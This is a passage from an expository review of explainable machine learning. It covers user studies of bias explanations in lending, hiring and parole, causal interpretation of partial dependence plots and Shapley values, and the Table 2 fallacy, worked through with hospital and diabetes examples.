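Reactions also varied with education. Among participants who saw the scorecard or the Shapley chart, 62% of those with higher education made a negative comment about the sexist decision, against 46% for the other decision. For those without higher education, the figures were 40% and 31%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If a bank relies on applicants to notice discrimination, it may hear least from people with less education.

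### Showing people the bias directly

These explanations all describe how a model treats individual cases, but designers can instead show how it treats groups. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for checking a system that recommends vacancies to job seekers. It displays four measures of fairness for each group, such as how often the system recommends vacancies to that group compared with the average. It also combines these measures into an overall score, and its home page shows the three groups that fare worst.

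The researchers asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose an attribute, such as age or gender, and name the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong.

Participants also took a test of how well they understood the measures. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Test scores didn't predict who would find the right group. The participants who found it had spent longer on the tasks and tended to be younger. Confidence wasn't a good guide to understanding either. How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

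Apparently people can see which group has the worst score without knowing what the score means. That may be enough to alert an employer to a problem, but it is a poor basis for choosing between measures of fairness, a choice Verheyden and colleagues hope people without technical training will help make. The small rise in test scores may understate what people learned, because they had completed a tutorial before the first test. The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know how many people would have found the right group with a simple table of recommendation rates.

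*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about bias improves decisions. The researchers asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole, using altered versions of the Florida records behind the COMPAS dispute. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how racially biased the AI was. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. They balanced the recommendations to favour no group and be right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

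| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Average gap in parole denials by sex | 22.9 points | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Average gap expected from tossing a coin | 27 points | 20 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts led to significantly fairer decisions than unaided judgement did, and marginally fairer decisions than balanced recommendations alone. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, and participants found the version with charts the hardest to use.

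The last row of the table seriously weakens this conclusion. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of which group it favoured. By this measure, even an unbiased person will usually have a gap, and it will tend to be larger when they make fewer decisions. With eight decisions, four for each race, a single denial changes one group's rate by 25 percentage points. People who tossed a coin for every case would have produced almost the same gaps by race as the participants did. Daish and colleagues say they checked for this with a simulation before the study and found no significant effect. Even so, the results are weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. A better test would give people the same number of decisions each time.

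### Why the results conflict

| Study | What people saw | Did they notice unfairness? | Were their decisions fairer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | Accuracy and background facts | Less often with more detail | No, they followed the model more |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Contributions of features | More often with clearer displays | The main outcome was trust, which fell |
| Goyal and colleagues | Contributions of features, including gender | Yes | No, less fair |
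| Goyal and colleagues | Contributions of features, including a proxy | No | No, less fair |
| Goyal and colleagues | The same, plus the approval gap and the link to gender | Yes | Fairer than with the chart alone |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Gendered words | Yes | More equal errors, but no fewer |
| John-Mathews | Shapley values, including gender | Yes | Participants made no decisions |
| John-Mathews | Counterfactuals without gender | No | Participants made no decisions |
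| Verheyden and colleagues | Fairness scores for each group | 42 of 70 found the worst-treated group | Not tested |
| Daish and colleagues | Simulated amount and direction of bias | About 60–65% read the chart correctly | Unclear |

Differences in what people were shown explain much of the disagreement about whether they notice unfairness. People tended to notice it when the display named the protected attribute or the disadvantaged group, and to miss it otherwise. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single experiment, such as gender against university in Goyal and colleagues' study, because the task stayed the same. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable. Verheyden and colleagues told people to look for bias, while Correll and colleagues asked them to predict exam results, and that difference alone could explain why more people found the problem when using the dashboard.

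Direct measures of bias aren't always enough for people to recognise an unfair model either. People who saw universities but no charts didn't change their view of the model when they learned about its approval gap. They also needed to know which colleges were for women.

The displays explain much less about people's decisions. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues and by Schoeffer and colleagues, the displays drew attention to gender, but people followed the biased model more in the first experiment and resisted it in the second. One possible reason is that gendered words are obviously irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, while a loan chart shows gender alongside relevant factors such as loan size. Nobody has tested this, and the two experiments measured fairness differently, one by approval rates and the other by errors.

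Incentives also affect whether people look at explanations. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI system's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalized women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests they preferred not to know about the discrimination.

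## When a model's prediction curve shows a causal effect

Auditors, loan officers and applicants use explanations to judge a model, but scientists want to use them to learn about the world. The four-step method Freiesleben and colleagues propose for scientists yields only associations. With a small change, the calculation can yield causal effects instead, but only under assumptions that nobody can check by looking at the model.

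### From a question to a curve

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate their method with data on pupils' grades in Portuguese and mathematics, both on a scale from 0 to 20, and 30 other features such as age and parents' education. An educator wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills.

The traditional approach is to fit a straight line and read the answer off its slope. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. But the line predicts grades badly. Its mean squared error on test data was 16.0, compared with 8.9 for a neural network that used all the features. The network has nearly 3,000 weights, though, and none of them corresponds to anything about pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore study the predictions of the whole network:

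1. State the question as a statistical quantity. Here it is E[Y | P], the average mathematics grade Y among pupils with Portuguese grade P.
2. Work out how to calculate this quantity from an ideal predictor. A network trained to minimize squared error approximates m(X) = E[Y | X], the average grade given all the features. Averaging its predictions over the pupils who have a given Portuguese grade gives the answer, since E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P]. If even an ideal predictor couldn't answer the question, a real one won't.
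3. Estimate the quantity with the trained model and the available data. Some grades were rare, so the researchers added six copies of the data with every Portuguese grade moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. They reasoned that pupils' performance and teachers' marking vary by about that much anyway.
4. Quantify the error. Some of it arises because the trained model differs from the ideal one, and some because the average covers a limited number of pupils. The researchers estimated both by resampling the data.

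Mathematics grades appeared to depend on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. The data included few pupils outside that range and the confidence bands there were wide, so the relationship might continue. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than the averaging.

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that one could estimate this curve directly from the data, without a neural network. Their method is more useful to scientists who already have a good predictive model, or who can use a model but can't get its training data.

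A headteacher couldn't conclude from the curve that tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades. Pupils with better Portuguese grades may also study more or have better-educated parents, and each point on the curve averages over the pupils who actually got that grade, with whatever other advantages they have. More data would narrow the confidence bands, but even with a perfect model and unlimited pupils, the curve would show only what to expect from a pupil who has a 15 in Portuguese, not from one whose grade rises to 15 because of tutoring.

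### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed a different way of averaging in 2001. A partial dependence plot shows a model's average prediction as one feature takes each of its values in turn. To draw one, software overwrites that feature with the same value in every record, leaves everything else alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for the next value. If T is the chosen feature, S stands for all the other features and f is the model, the height of the curve at t is

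PD(t) = Σₛ f(t, s) P(s)

The curve for school grades weights each prediction by P(s | t), which is how common the other features s are among people with the value t. Partial dependence weights predictions by P(s), which is how common those features are among everyone, so every point on a partial dependence plot averages over the same mix of people.

Zhao and Hastie (2019) note in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that in an additive model, a feature's partial dependence plot is the model's own curve for that feature, shifted up or down by a constant. What follows therefore applies to transparent models like the one for pneumonia, as well as to opaque ones.

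Zhao and Hastie's main observation is that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects. To see why, suppose we want E[Y | do(T = t)], the average outcome if somebody set T to t for everyone. We can split the population by the other features:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σₛ E[Y | do(T = t), S = s] × P(s | do(T = t))

Two assumptions turn this into something we can calculate from ordinary records:

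- T doesn't affect any of the features in S. Setting T then leaves those features as they were, so P(s | do(T = t)) = P(s).
- Among people with the same s, those who happened to have different values of T are otherwise comparable. Setting T to t then has the same average result as observing it, so E[Y | do(T = t), S = s] = E[Y | T = t, S = s].

Substituting these gives the back-door adjustment formula:

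E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σₛ E[Y | T = t, S = s] × P(s)

If the model predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features, then f(t, s) = E[Y | T = t, S = s], and the right-hand side is the partial dependence plot.

Pearl's back-door criterion is a way of checking the two assumptions on a causal graph. It requires that S contain no effects of T, and that S block every back-door path, meaning any route between T and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into T. Such a route can make T and Y move together even if T has no effect on Y. The usual culprit is a confounder, and including it in S blocks the route. (A collider already blocks a route, and including it can open the route again.)

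*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, is stricter, warning that partial dependence shows association, not cause and effect. This is a sensible default, since few people who draw these plots check the back-door criterion. But even when the criterion isn't met, the plot doesn't generally show the plain association between a feature and an outcome.

### A treatment that looks harmful

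Suppose a hospital has the following patients, and that doctors decide whom to treat by severity and otherwise at random.

| | Share of patients | Receive treatment | Die if treated | Die if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The treatment helps both groups, but 25% of treated patients die (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%), compared with 18% of untreated patients (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). The treatment looks harmful because doctors mostly give it to patients already in danger.

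Now suppose a model uses both treatment and severity, and predicts all these death rates correctly. Its partial dependence plot for treatment averages over all patients, half of them severe. The curve is at 17.5% for treatment (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%) and 30% for no treatment (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%). The difference of 12.5 percentage points is the true effect of treating everyone instead of nobody. If we averaged the same model's predictions the way Freiesleben and colleagues did for school grades, we would get the raw rates of 25% and 18%.

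Treatment lowers the risk by 20 points for patients with severe illness but only 5 points for those with mild illness, a difference the average doesn't show. Software can show it by drawing a separate line for each patient, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence plot is the average of these lines.

Half of all patients receive treatment, so the same model's partial dependence curve for severity is at 40% for severe cases (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50%) and 7.5% for mild ones (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10%), a gap of 32.5 points. But 34% of severe patients in this hospital die, compared with 9% of mild patients. Nothing confounds severity in this example, so its total effect is the difference between these two death rates, 25 points.

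The plot overstates the total effect because severity influences treatment. Severe patients are more likely to get the care that saves them, but the software changes each patient's severity without changing their treatment. Treatment mediates severity's effect, so the plot for severity fails the back-door criterion. The 32.5 points measure a direct effect, which is how much severity would matter if doctors ignored it when choosing whom to treat.

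The treatment curve therefore shows a total effect, unlike the severity curve, although both come from the same perfectly accurate model. Someone who saw only the two plots couldn't tell which one showed a total effect.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy because the second table in their papers often lists an adjusted estimate for every variable in a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn that such tables encourage readers to interpret all the estimates in the same way.

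Their example is a study of how HIV infection affects the ten-year risk of stroke. Age and smoking may influence both infection and strokes, so the regression includes them as confounders. If that causal graph is right, the coefficient for HIV measures its total effect on someone of a given age and smoking level. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, because the regression holds HIV status fixed. The coefficient for age leaves out any effect through smoking or HIV.

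These coefficients may not even be correct as direct effects. Suppose some unrecorded trait makes people more likely both to smoke and to have strokes. The estimate for HIV is still sound, because the trait is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. But the coefficient for smoking includes some of the trait's effect. The coefficient for age is biased too, because smoking is a collider: age and the trait both affect it, so holding it fixed creates an association between them.

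Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the estimate for the main exposure, or using a separate regression for each total effect. If there is no unrecorded trait, a researcher could estimate the effect of HIV with all three variables in the regression, the effect of smoking with HIV left out, and the effect of age with age alone. In our hospital, a model without treatment would give the correct 25-point effect of severity but no estimate of the effect of treatment. DAGitty's teaching page *The Table 2 Fallacy* gives the general rule that we can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total causal effect.

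The mistake is still common in published research, according to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates it with data on nearly 3 million births in California. Some researchers want direct effects, which the back-door criterion doesn't cover because it excludes mediators. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) derives a condition under which coefficients in linear models keep a causal meaning even when the regression includes mediators.

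There are many more chances to make this mistake with a readable machine learning model. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature curves, which amounts to a Table 2 with 46 rows. An epidemiologist chooses variables to suit one main exposure, but developers choose features that improve predictions, so there may be no curve that shows a total effect. Freiesleben and colleagues mention that every curve would have a causal meaning if the features all affected the outcome and were causally independent of one another. Few medical records meet those conditions, since age affects most of what a doctor measures.

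### Air pollution, distance and headlines

Zhao and Hastie used public datasets to try reading partial dependence plots causally. One dataset contained house prices and other information for 506 areas around Boston, and earlier researchers had used it to estimate how much people would pay for clean air. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of opaque model on it and plotted predicted prices against the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The predicted prices hardly changed until the concentration reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale and then fell sharply, whereas the earlier researchers had assumed a smooth relationship.

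The causal reading requires that pollution not affect any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. Zhao and Hastie considered the first assumption reasonable because pollution mostly results from things like industry and roads. But it may not hold, because one of the other features is the percentage of lower-class residents. If richer people move away from dirty air, pollution affects this percentage, which makes it a mediator. Zhao and Hastie say that their causal assumptions are only subjective judgements, and that the sharp fall could be due to confounding.

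In the raw data, houses farther from the city's employment centres were more expensive. But when Zhao and Hastie changed only the distance in a random forest's inputs, the predicted price was higher close to the centres, especially very close. Their explanation is that people like living near their work but dislike other features of central areas, such as crime. They argue that these other features are unlikely to determine an area's location, so the raw trend shows the total effect of distance and the model's curves show the direct effect. In our hospital's treatment data, by contrast, the raw rates were misleading and the model's curve was right.

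Zhao and Hastie also studied 39,797 online news articles. Articles with strongly positive or negative headlines got up to 30% more shares than those with neutral ones. Publishers usually choose the headline late, so Zhao and Hastie treated all the other features as possible confounders. The partial dependence plot then showed an effect of no more than 10%. If their assumptions are right, most of the apparent advantage of an emotional headline came from other differences between the articles.

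None of these results comes from an experiment. Zhao and Hastie stress that the plots can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace randomized trials or carefully designed observational studies.

### Missing confounders and poor models

If our hospital hadn't recorded severity, the most accurate model possible would predict a 25% risk for treated patients and 18% for untreated ones. Its partial dependence plot would make the treatment appear to increase the risk of death. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital wouldn't expose the problem, because its predictions would be correct for them, just as the pneumonia model's predictions were correct for asthmatics.

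Even with every confounder recorded, the plot can be wrong if the model fits the data too loosely or too closely. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) compared three models trained on simulated data, where the true curves were known. A linear model was too simple and produced straight lines for curved relationships. A random forest fitted the training data too closely and produced jagged curves. A support vector machine, which had low error on both training and test data, came closest to the true curves.

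Chance can also make an effect appear where none exists. Molnar and colleagues simulated a feature that had no influence on the outcome and trained a random forest on 100 records. They repeated this ten times with new data, and the feature's curve varied noticeably. They recommend retraining the model several times to see how much its curves vary, and the last of Freiesleben and colleagues' four steps also requires this. Comparing different algorithms also helps. When Zhao and Hastie examined whether a car's acceleration affects its fuel economy, all three of their algorithms showed at most a small effect, but its direction differed between them.

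### Patients who don't exist

To draw a partial dependence plot, software combines each value of a feature with everyone's other features and averages the model's predictions. Some of these combinations never occur. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of young workers with long tenure. The model still predicts a wage for a 20-year-old with 25 years at a company, and that prediction counts as much as any other in the average.

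This can ruin a causal estimate. Suppose our hospital treated every severe patient. The records would include no untreated severe patients, so the model's prediction for one could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the algorithm. The curve for no treatment could then be anywhere from 5% to 55%, while the curve for treatment stayed at 17.5%. The plot might show that the treatment saves many lives or that it kills people, and we couldn't use the records to determine which is true. Zhao's (2024) talk *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables..."* connects this problem to the overlap assumption in causal inference, which requires that people of every kind have some chance of receiving each treatment.

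The problem also arises in practice. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations by using them to reconstruct a model's predictions. On one real dataset, partial dependence plots of a support vector machine did far worse than guessing the model's average prediction every time. The researchers left that dataset out of their study because this result dominated the averages, though they acknowledge it was the clearest real example of the failure they warn about.

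Accumulated local effects plots avoid most unrealistic combinations of feature values. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains that software divides a feature's range into many short intervals. For each interval, it uses only the people whose values fall there and calculates how much their predictions change when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. A 20-year-old's tenure might change from one year to two, but never to 25. The software then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages across intervals.

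However, the resulting curve measures a different causal effect. For a feature with two values, Zhao's version of the method averages the change among people who have the lower value. In our original hospital, this gives severity an effect of 37 points, because only 20% of mild patients receive treatment (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 40). Zhao shows that, under suitable assumptions, this is a natural direct effect, which here means how much the death rate among mild patients would rise if they became severe but doctors went on treating them as mild. For the treatment itself, the method gives a reduction of 8 points, not 12.5, because it averages over untreated patients, most of whom are mild and have less to gain.

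So three ways of measuring the effect of severity give 25, 32.5 and 37 points, even though the model and the arithmetic contain no errors. A researcher has to decide which effect they want to measure before choosing a plot.

### The same records with a different cause

We have assumed that patients' illnesses were severe or mild before doctors decided whom to treat. Suppose instead that doctors chose whom to treat by tossing a coin, and that the "severe" column records complications that appeared afterwards, many of them caused by the treatment. Every number in the hospital's table could stay the same, with 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients having complications.

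In that case, the raw death rates are right. The treatment raises the death rate from 18% to 25% because the complications it causes outweigh its benefits. The partial dependence plot still shows a reduction of 12.5 points, but this is a direct effect that leaves out the complications. The records, the model and the plot are identical in both stories, but the hospital should keep using the treatment if the first is true and stop if the second is.

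Some algorithms try to infer a causal graph from data by testing which variables are independent of each other, sometimes while holding others fixed. They couldn't choose between the two stories, because any two of treatment, severity and death are associated whether or not the third is held fixed. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that such algorithms generally return a set of graphs that fit the data equally well, and describes the results as candidate hypotheses. To learn which story is true of our hospital, somebody would have to find out when the staff filled in the column.

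### Causal dependence plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, respond to these problems by making the user state the causal assumptions before drawing anything. The user supplies a causal model of how the features affect one another. For each value of the chosen feature, the software then

1. sets the feature to that value in every record,
2. uses the causal model to simulate how the other features would change as a result,
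3. runs the predictive model on the altered records, and
4. averages the predictions.

Loftus and colleagues call the result a total dependence plot. A partial dependence plot is made without the simulation, so the other features don't change. They prove that it is therefore a special case of their method, one that shows how a model's predictions depend directly on a feature when everything the feature affects stays at its observed value.

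In our hospital, the causal model would specify that doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. When the software changed a patient's condition to severe, it would also set the patient's chance of treatment to 80%. The curve would be at 34% for severe cases and 9% for mild ones, which gives the correct total effect of 25 percentage points. The same predictive model can therefore give the total effects of both treatment and severity, without the separate models that Westreich and Greenland recommend for regression tables.

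Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on real measurements of proteins in human cells to predict the level of one protein, p44/42, and used a published causal graph of how the proteins affect one another. Increasing another protein, PKA, raised the predicted level of p44/42 in the total dependence plot but lowered it in the partial dependence plot. Plots of accumulated local effects and Shapley values also showed a decrease. A biologist who increased PKA in a real cell couldn't easily stop the other proteins from responding, so the total dependence plot is closer to what such an experiment would test.

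Users who aren't sure of the causal graph can draw the plot for several graphs and show the range. For our hospital's treatment, the range would run from a reduction of 12.5 points, if severity came first, to an increase of 7 points, if the column records complications. The range isn't a confidence interval, and it covers only the graphs the user lists. But the hospital would see that its conclusion depends on something the records don't contain.

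The plots also describe a model's predictions, which may not match real outcomes. Loftus and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which higher parental income raises graduates' salaries by increasing school funding, but also lowers salaries directly. They trained a random forest on these data and gave the software the correct causal graph. The plot still showed a positive direct effect of parents' income, because the random forest had learned one.

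## What feature importance scores say about causes

A prediction curve can show an association, a direct effect or a total effect, depending on how software averages the model's predictions. Feature importance scores depend on averaging too. To calculate a Shapley value, software reveals a person's features one at a time and fills in the rest at each step. Researchers have proposed three ways of filling them in, and "importance" means something different in each.

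### Three meanings of importance

Suppose two features are always equal, both 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. A model uses only the first feature and outputs its value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use almost the same example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. We want to know how much each feature contributes to the output for someone whose features are both 1.

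With nothing revealed, the expected output is 0, the population average. Revealing the first feature always brings it to 1. The three methods differ in what happens when the software reveals only the second feature:

- **Marginal:** The software draws the hidden feature from the whole population, ignoring what it has revealed. The first feature is still equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the expected output stays at 0.
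- **Conditional:** The software draws the hidden feature from people who share the revealed value. Their first feature is always 1, so the expected output is 1.
- **Causal:** The software works out what would happen if somebody set the second feature to 1 in the world. If the second feature causes the first, the first also becomes 1. If the first causes the second, or something else causes both, the first doesn't respond.

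| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal, if the second feature causes the first | Causal, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output with only the second feature revealed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of the first feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score of the second feature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The marginal scores show which features the model uses. The conditional scores show how informative each feature is about the model's output and, if the model is accurate, about the outcome. Here either feature alone provides all of this information, so the conditional scores divide the importance between them. The causal scores show how the output would change if someone changed a feature in the world.

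Many researchers call the marginal version "interventional", which can be confusing. They mean an intervention on the model's inputs, which changes nothing in the world.

The earlier scores for our invented lender used marginal averaging. When one feature is revealed, marginal averaging gives the partial dependence plot, and conditional averaging gives the kind of curve that Freiesleben and colleagues drew for school grades. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in records about people.

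### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one for explaining a model. They distinguish a feature of a person from the matching input to the software. Someone's age may affect their health, but typing a different age into a form doesn't change the other entries. One can therefore set some inputs and draw the rest independently of them, without knowing what causes what in the world. On this view, the conditional score of 0.5 for the second feature is a mistake, because changing that input never changes the output.

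SHAP is the most popular software for Shapley values. Its inventors defined its scores with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages were the right goal in the first place.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) say the answer depends on what the scores are for. Rejected loan applicants want to know about the bank's model, so their scores should be true to the model. Biologists looking for genes that affect a drug's success don't care about one particular model, so their scores should be true to the data.

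For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, in order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

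where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the average. Resetting the feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly this amount. The experiment also measured only the predicted risk, and an applicant can lower that without becoming any more likely to repay.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They used a Lasso, a model that tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and leave out the others. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than chance would. The conditional ranking, which assigns some importance to genes that the model left out but could have used instead, found more than the marginal one.

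A biologist might accept some false leads to avoid missing a real cause, so the conditional ranking is a reasonable way to choose genes for experiments. But it can't show which genes in a correlated group are causes. The simulation was also a favourable case, because no gene could be an effect of the drug response or share a hidden cause with it. Chen and colleagues got similar results by using marginal scores with an Elastic Net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional scores.

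In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give better evidence that conditional scores describe the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from yes-or-no answers about ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest.

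Frye and colleagues also think that the marginal version can fail to explain the model correctly, because it creates people who don't exist. They tested this on artificial records with 20 features, where an outlier was a record whose first five features broke the usual pattern. Their detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the highest scores. The marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often, but the researchers knew the true distribution of these records. Anyone with real data has to estimate it, and may do so poorly.

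### When the second feature is a protected attribute

Suppose the second of our two equal features is a protected attribute. The model doesn't read it, so its marginal score is 0. But the model treats everyone exactly as it would if it did read the attribute, and the attribute's conditional score of 0.5 reflects this connection.

A company could take advantage of this. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The two models had similar conditional scores.

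Conditional scores have a drawback for individual applicants, which our lender illustrates. Every flagged applicant scores 1.95 below the average.

| | Postcode, marginal | Group, marginal | Postcode, conditional | Group, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicant from group A | −1.95 | 0 | −2.325 | +0.375 |
| Flagged applicant from group B | −1.95 | 0 | −1.575 | −0.375 |

An auditor can learn from the conditional scores that group membership carries information about the lender's decisions. But a letter telling the second applicant that they lost 0.375 points for belonging to group B would misdescribe the formula, which treats both applicants identically. The marginal scores are more accurate for a notice that someone might contest.

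A nonzero conditional score doesn't prove that a model uses an unfair proxy, because a legitimate feature such as income can also differ between groups. Chen and colleagues see conditional scores as one tool for finding such hidden dependence and note that an auditor could also just check which features correlate with the protected attribute. Ferrara used both versions of Shapley values in the test that compares them across groups, and still describes the choice between the versions as controversial.

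### Breakfast and diabetes

The conditional version can mislead scientists, even though it may seem to be what they need because it describes the data and not a particular model. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that this can happen even with only two features and a perfect model.

In their example, a doctor measures patients' blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patients have ignored an instruction to skip breakfast. Their glucose follows the equation

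glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake is normally distributed with a mean of 60 grams and a standard deviation of 25. The noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, and diabetes has no effect on breakfast.

Consider two patients with a glucose of 135. One ate 30 grams of carbohydrate. We would expect a glucose of 97 after that breakfast without diabetes and 137 with it, so this patient almost certainly has diabetes. The other ate 100 grams, for which the expected values are 125 and 165, so a reading of 135 is unremarkable for a healthy person. Combining these comparisons with the 15% base rate gives

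P(diabetes | glucose, carbohydrate) = σ(0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 105) − ln(17/3))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability is 99.6% for the first patient and 0.3% for the second.

A good model has to use breakfast size, because even the best possible model would misclassify about 5% of patients using glucose alone, compared with about 1.5% using both. But someone who saw from the importance scores that large breakfasts make the model less likely to predict diabetes might conclude that large breakfasts prevent it.

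Glucose is a collider here, because arrows from breakfast and diabetes both point into it. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among patients in general. Among patients with the same glucose, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes, since something else must have raised their reading. Researchers call this kind of association collider bias.

Breakfast is also a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a model by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. It carries no information about diabetes by itself, but the model can use it to calculate how much of a high reading to discount.

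Suppressors complicate ethical audits too. Suppose two groups commit offences equally often, but police are twice as likely to record an offence in one of them. A model that predicts offending from arrest records could use group membership to correct for this. Group membership would get a nonzero importance score, yet removing it would make the model harsher on the group that police watch more closely. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, similarly say that it may be desirable for a model to use race or sex only to remove their influence on predictions of reoffending. Auditors can't use an importance score to distinguish this from discrimination.

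### Shapley values that avoid collider bias

Martin and Haufe propose a score called cc-Shapley, short for "causal context". It uses the usual Shapley weights, but it sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them:

φcc(Xⱼ) = Σ over sets S without Xⱼ of weight(S) × ( E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

The outcome is Y, Xⱼ is the feature whose importance we want, and S is the set of features that form its context.

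To see why this works, imagine a doctor used a drip to fix everyone's glucose at 135. The reading would no longer depend on diabetes or on breakfast, so the doctor could learn nothing about diabetes from what a patient ate. Breakfast therefore gets a score of zero. Nothing in the example affects what patients eat, so setting their breakfast is equivalent to observing it, and glucose keeps its ordinary score.

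The scores for the two patients are below, on a scale where 1 is a probability of 100%. The average patient's risk is 0.15.

| Carbohydrate eaten | Probability of diabetes | Breakfast, conditional | Glucose, conditional | Breakfast, cc-Shapley | Glucose, cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 0.996 | +0.31 | +0.53 | 0 | +0.53 |
| 100 g | 0.003 | −0.18 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |

Apart from rounding, the conditional scores add up to the difference between each patient's probability and 0.15, but the cc-Shapley scores don't. Their total for the second patient implies a slightly above-average risk, when the risk is only 0.3%. A scientist may be glad that the false effect of breakfast is gone, but a doctor checking why the model cleared this patient would miss the main reason.

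The new scores don't measure causal effect either. In this example, glucose gets a large score although it doesn't cause diabetes. In the formula, the other features are set but Xⱼ is only observed, so a symptom of the outcome can score as highly as a cause.

Collider bias can also reverse the apparent effect of a real cause. In a second simulation, a high body mass index made diabetes more likely, and both raised blood sugar. Under the conditional scores, a high body mass index counted as evidence against diabetes, since it could also explain high blood sugar. The cc-Shapley scores had the correct sign.

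Martin and Haufe's only real data are protein measurements like those Loftus and colleagues used, again with a published causal graph. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. One of the seven, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA when considered alone. Its conditional scores were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley scores remained slightly positive. The scores of another, Jnk, followed much the same pattern as PKC's under both methods.

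This is weak evidence that the method gives correct answers about cells. The researchers used the published graph to fit a causal model to the measurements, then scored samples generated by that model. They had no independent record of how important each protein really is. The results show that the method makes a difference on realistic data, and that the difference is in the expected direction if the graph is right.

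### Earlier causal versions

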